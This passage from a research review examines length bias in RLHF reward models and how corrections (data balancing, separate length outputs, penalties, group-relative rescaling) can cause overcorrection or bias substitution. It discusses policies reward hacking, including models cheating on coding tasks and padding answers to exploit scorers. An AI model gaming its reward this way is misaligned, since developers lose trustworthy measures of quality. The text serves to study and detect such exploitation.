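Each pairing also needs several runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs on coding tasks in which the model could cheat, and dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which half of the responses cheated. When they used five runs of one set-up to estimate the median onset in five other runs of the same set-up, the average error was 23.5%. With only one run per scorer, researchers could easily mistake that variation for a failure of the probe.

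Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach the halfway mark sooner. This is consistent with the results on exposure, because Lyu and colleagues compared patterns competing within one run, while Deng and colleagues compared different policies and training settings. Sampling more responses per prompt made hacking start earlier, and starting with easy problems tended to do the same. A simulator that accounted for these settings and was fitted to ten runs of a smaller model predicted the median onset for eight new set-ups with an error of 11.3%. The cutoff for a length probe may therefore need to change with the training settings.

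The results should include a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, since a high correlation between probe values and outcomes could hide misses or false alarms. Suppose that policies exploit length in 20 of 100 scorers, and that the probe catches 80% of those and gives a false alarm on 20% of the rest. It would raise 16 correct alarms and 16 false ones. The detection rate can also be estimated more precisely when there are more exploited scorers. If a probe catches 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 44% to 97%, while 40 out of 50 narrows it to between 66% and 90%.

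A length probe should also have to predict better than other methods, including simpler ones. If nearly every scorer in the study lengthens responses, always predicting longer responses would be right most of the time without any measurement. Exposure is harder to beat. To measure it, the researchers would need to define particular kinds of padding, such as restating the question or adding a closing summary, and count how often the policy produces each one and how often the scorer rewards it. That is more work than counting tokens, but it would show a developer what to look for in the responses.

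*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) instead questions a policy's checkpoints directly during training, which gives about 40 steps' warning before hacking becomes frequent. Like the Evaluator Stress Test, this method can help a developer stop a run early but can't help them choose a scorer before the run starts.

With small models, the training would take a manageable amount of compute. Lyu and colleagues' main runs averaged 4.8 hours each, with the policy and judge sharing one GPU. At that rate, training three times on each of 100 scorers would take about 1,440 GPU hours, less than a sixth of what Deng and colleagues used.

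## What happens when the length dependence is removed

Developers can test whether a scorer's preference for long answers is a flaw by removing it, training a policy on the corrected score, and measuring the policy's quality independently. If the preference was harmful, quality should improve. Developers can correct for it in the preference data, the reward model, or the reward calculated during training.

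### Balancing the preference data

A reward model may learn to favour length because the longer answer is preferred more often in its training data. Singhal and colleagues tested this by balancing the data. They grouped comparisons into ten-token bins by how much longer or shorter the preferred answer was than the rejected one, then matched opposite bins in size, so that preferred answers about 50 tokens longer, for example, were as common as those about 50 tokens shorter.

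They also tried adding comparisons in which the rejected answer was a preferred answer to a different prompt. Such an answer may be long and well written but is off topic, so a reward model can't use length to identify it as the rejected one.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length correlation, standard data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Length correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
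| Length correlation, off-topic answers added | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy, standard data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy, off-topic answers added | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the positive correlation, but it also removed most of the reward model's ability to predict people's choices. Its accuracy fell to 52.6%, below the 55.7% that always choosing the longer answer would achieve. The standard reward model may have learned little besides length. Balancing usually discards comparisons, though, and less data could also lower accuracy.

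On RLCD, balancing the training data for length barely changed the correlation between length and reward, so an imbalance in the labels can't have been its main source. For example, a reward model that has learned to give detailed responses higher scores will still score longer samples higher, even when its training data are balanced for length.

Adding off-topic answers worked better. It lowered the correlation between length and reward on all three datasets, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The reward models could therefore predict the labels at least as well while depending less on length.

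### Scoring length separately

A reward model can also learn length and quality as two separate scores. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave their reward model two outputs, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred. An additional loss term is

|correlation of r_Q with length| − correlation of r_L with length

Minimising this term pushes the first correlation towards 0 and the second towards 1. Another term makes the two outputs use different directions in the model's internal representation. The researchers then discard r_L and train the policy on r_Q alone.

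On a public set of conversations, r_Q had a correlation of −0.03 with length and matched people's choices 69.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a standard reward model. Removing the correlation therefore reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

r_Q still tended to score longer answers higher after the length dependence was removed. It matched people's preferences 82.4% of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that r_Q scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of them. The standard reward model did so in about 78%. The correlation of −0.03 is pooled, so it can hide this tendency.

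The policies trained on r_Q did improve. The researchers trained many policies with different settings, had GPT-4 compare their responses with the starting model's, and compared the best results at each average length. Above about 210 tokens, policies trained on r_Q did better than those trained on the standard reward, with both training algorithms. Eight students also preferred the responses of policies trained on r_Q when the researchers matched the policies for average length. A general preference for long answers can't explain these results, because the policies being compared wrote about the same amount.

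### When people want the longer answer

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that such corrections go too far, because some prompts call for longer answers. Their reward model also has separate outputs for quality and length, but it keeps both:

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y)

The weight w(x) depends only on the prompt, and the reward model learns it from people's choices. Bu and colleagues used WebGPT to compare this method with data balancing and with *ODIN*'s method. They then trained a policy with PPO against each reward model, starting from a policy whose responses averaged 198 tokens.

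| Reward model | Length correlation | Accuracy | Errors when people preferred the longer answer | Errors when people preferred the shorter answer | Policy's mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.51 | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Balanced data | −0.11 | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| Length output discarded | −0.07 | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| Length weighted by prompt | −0.02 | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

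The standard model's figures imply that people preferred the longer answer in about 59% of the pairs. The standard model chose it in about 74%. The two older corrections reduced this to about 48%, well below the human figure, and weighting length by prompt reduced it to about 60%. All three corrected models have correlations close to zero, so the correlation doesn't show which of them overcorrected.

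The correlation between reward and response length also does not predict how long the policy's responses will be. The reward model with prompt-dependent weights had a slightly negative correlation, but the policy trained on it wrote responses 15% longer than the starting policy's.

GPT-4o compared each new policy with the one trained on the standard reward. The policy trained with balanced data won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, the one trained without the length output won 28% and lost 31%, and the one trained with prompt-dependent weights won 37% and lost 28%. The first policy wrote less than half as much as its opponent, so its losses could be explained by a judge that prefers longer responses. The third policy also wrote shorter responses than its opponent, so that preference can't explain why it won more often than it lost.

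Bu and colleagues sorted the comparisons in the table by which answer people preferred, although their names for the two groups of errors, "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral", suggest different types of prompt. The lower error rates therefore don't show that the model had learned which prompts call for detail. A test across several kinds of forum question gives more direct evidence that it had, because the model's reliance on length varied between them in roughly the same way as people's ratings did. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because in four further tests with other datasets or starting models, the method beat both older corrections every time but beat the standard reward model only once.

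### Penalties and rescaling during training

A developer can also restrain length during policy training without changing the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tried this with PPO. On WebGPT, adjusting each score by a running mean and standard deviation cut the average response from 230 tokens to 128. Simulated annotators preferred the shorter responses to those from standard PPO 49% of the time, so the extra hundred tokens made almost no difference to their judgement. With the same adjustment, the win rates against standard PPO were lower on Stack (46%) and RLCD (41%). Adding a length penalty stopped the reward from rising at all on WebGPT and Stack.

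Li, Lou and colleagues offer an explanation for why penalties often fail. If the reward is r − λ · length, a response can earn more by being shorter, however bad it is. In their experiments, responses shrank quickly and the task reward fell at every value of λ they tried. Their alternative, group-relative reward rescaling, divides the reward instead:

r′ = r / (1 + α · length / mean length of the group)

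The task reward r lies between 0 and 1. A response that scores close to 1 gains the most from being short, and one that scores 0 gains nothing. Comparing each response's length with the group's mean allows longer responses to prompts that need them. The researchers set α as high as they can while ensuring that, in almost every group, a top-scoring response of average length does not get a negative advantage.

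For chat, they took a public reward model's score for the response, subtracted its score for a reference answer, and used the logistic function σ to convert the difference to a number r between 0 and 1. They set α to 0.00133, so a response twice the average length loses at most about 0.0013 compared with one of average length. When a response scores the same as the reference answer, one more point from the reward model adds 0.23 to r, and the length penalty is negligible. When it scores seven points higher, another point adds only 0.0006, and shortening the response can gain more. This probably explains why responses in their runs first grew and later shrank.

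The table shows results for two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both use an LLM judge, but only the AlpacaEval scores include a statistical correction for length.

| | Arena-Hard score | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
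| Qwen3-4B, with rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, with rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

GRPO alone raised the larger model's Arena-Hard score by 13.4 points. Rescaling added another 2.2 points and kept responses at almost their original length. A judge with a length bias should have favoured the plain GRPO model, whose responses were twice as long, so the extra length appears to have added little.

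The smaller model gives stronger evidence that the length dependence was a flaw. Plain GRPO lowered its AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9, while rescaling raised it to 44.1. Part of that gap could come from the benchmark's length correction, which can undervalue good long answers.

### A penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues used the same reward model as Li, Lou and colleagues but measured more of what changed in the policy. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on general instructions, using the reward

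r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. At λ = 8, a 200-token response loses 16 points.

The penalty shortened the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change. But on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether they were right. Right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones 65% of the time, down from 72%. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the changes.

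Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias pushes the policy towards another. They suggest that when training penalises every token, a policy can gain twice by leaving out expressions of doubt, because the answer gets shorter and reward models tend to favour confident answers.

The experiment is clear evidence that a length penalty can harm accuracy, but it is weaker evidence for this mechanism. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, so other changes in the answers may have caused most of the drop. The researchers also chose λ in advance instead of matching it to a measured length bias. This reward model already penalised padding in Fein and colleagues' mathematics experiment, so the penalty may have created a preference for short answers where there was little bias to correct.

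### Why a fixed set of responses can't certify the correction

Many corrections do start from a measured bias. They estimate how much the score depends on length and subtract that amount. Lamparth and colleagues formalise this with linear reliance, the set of coefficients from a regression of the score on several features of the response. If φ is the list of features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and the averages cover the audit responses, the coefficients are

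g = (average of φφᵀ)⁻¹ · (average of φr)

With g_length as the coefficient on length, the corrected reward is

r′ = r − g_length · length

This step is a projection that makes the length coefficient exactly zero on the audit responses and leaves every other coefficient unchanged. Checking the length coefficient on those responses will therefore always suggest success, whatever happens in training.

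The effect on the trained policy depends on the starting policy's responses. When optimisation is weak, training changes a feature's mean by about Cov(feature, r)/β, where the covariance is over those responses. Subtracting g_length · length from the reward therefore subtracts about g_length · Cov(feature, length)/β from that change. This affects every feature that covaries with length. If longer responses were usually better, the correction also removes some of the improvement in quality.

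Lamparth and colleagues classify the result by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They check whether true quality rose or fell, and whether any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the remaining features are known.

The four starting policies in their proof lead to four different outcomes. Each response has three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The original reward is their sum, and the true reward is quality alone. In the audit responses the three features are uncorrelated, so each has a coefficient of 1, and the corrected reward is confidence plus quality. The starting policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. The covariance formula is exact because the features are normally distributed. The table gives the changes at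 β = 1. It reverses one correlation from the proof so that confidence rises instead of falling.

| Length–confidence correlation in the starting policy | Length–quality correlation in the starting policy | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
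| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third case, the starting policy's longer responses are less confident and slightly better. The original reward for length therefore lowered confidence and raised quality, and removing it reverses both effects. The correction could also leave both confidence and quality unchanged. The audit responses and their scores are the same in every case, so they can't be used to predict which outcome will occur.

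The classification labels any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease, as substitution or contamination. In the original proof, confidence decreases, which a developer worried about overconfidence would welcome. The size and direction of the changes are therefore more informative than the labels.

The choice of audit responses can also change the correction. If a reward falls with length among short responses and rises with length among long ones, the estimated length coefficient depends on which lengths the audit includes. In a simulated example, shifting the audit towards shorter responses changed the coefficient from +1.0 to −1.4. The correction based on +1.0 lowered true quality, while the one based on −1.4 raised it.

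If the audit responses come from the starting policy, a researcher who knows β can estimate the features' means after training on r by weighting each response by exp(r/β), and after training on r′ by using exp(r′/β) instead. These estimates become unreliable if training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces. They also require measurements of the other features and of true quality, which a length correlation doesn't provide.

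### Measuring several features of the trained policy

The alternative is to train one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then measure both. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the changes in true quality and in every spurious feature are enough to identify the outcome. The proof is short because those changes define the outcomes, but it helps researchers decide what to report. They recommend tracking correctness, along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy, for two or more starting policies. Researchers can generate the responses with best-of-N selection or a short training run.

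Even this check can only rule out harm to the listed features. Averages can also hide changes, since a policy could become overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones without changing its mean confidence.

Sycophancy belongs on the list because it can vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to posts in which Reddit users had judged the author to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the author's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although the GRPO experiment found no significant change in it. The relationship may differ elsewhere, since Beigi and colleagues found that a detector trained on sycophancy also shortened responses.

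Lamparth and colleagues tested two published corrections with best-of-N selection. The correction that had nearly eliminated the pooled length correlation on AlpacaEval lowered the length-controlled win rate for two of the five reward models and raised it for two others. On school mathematics problems, it reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points for one model. Fein and colleagues' method of removing a "verbosity direction" did better, improving true quality for four of the five reward models.

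Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. Five had at least one setting in which true quality fell, though in two of them only the new tests revealed this. Twelve reported better policies but not how other features changed, which is needed to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure how the correction affected the quality of a policy's responses. None of the 30 reported enough to certify a successful correction, but most did not collect the evidence this standard requires, so their corrections may still have succeeded.

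The chat experiments on group-relative rescaling also don't measure factual accuracy, stated confidence or sycophancy. They report only judges' preferences and response length, and a judge may prefer a concise, confident answer without noticing that it is wrong. In mathematics, automatic checking measures correctness directly. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 39.4% to 46.9% with rescaling, compared with 44.7% under plain GRPO, and the responses were about a third shorter than plain GRPO's.

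Rescaling may well avoid the damage seen with the fixed penalty, because it gives a bad response little credit for being short. But it can still reward a high-scoring response for dropping a useful qualification. Running the TriviaQA and confidence tests on the rescaled Qwen3 models would show whether that happened.

A near-zero correlation between reward and length therefore doesn't show that an objective is safe from exploitation. In the four-policy proof, the corrected reward has no correlation with length on the audit responses, yet it rewards confidence as strongly as it rewards quality.
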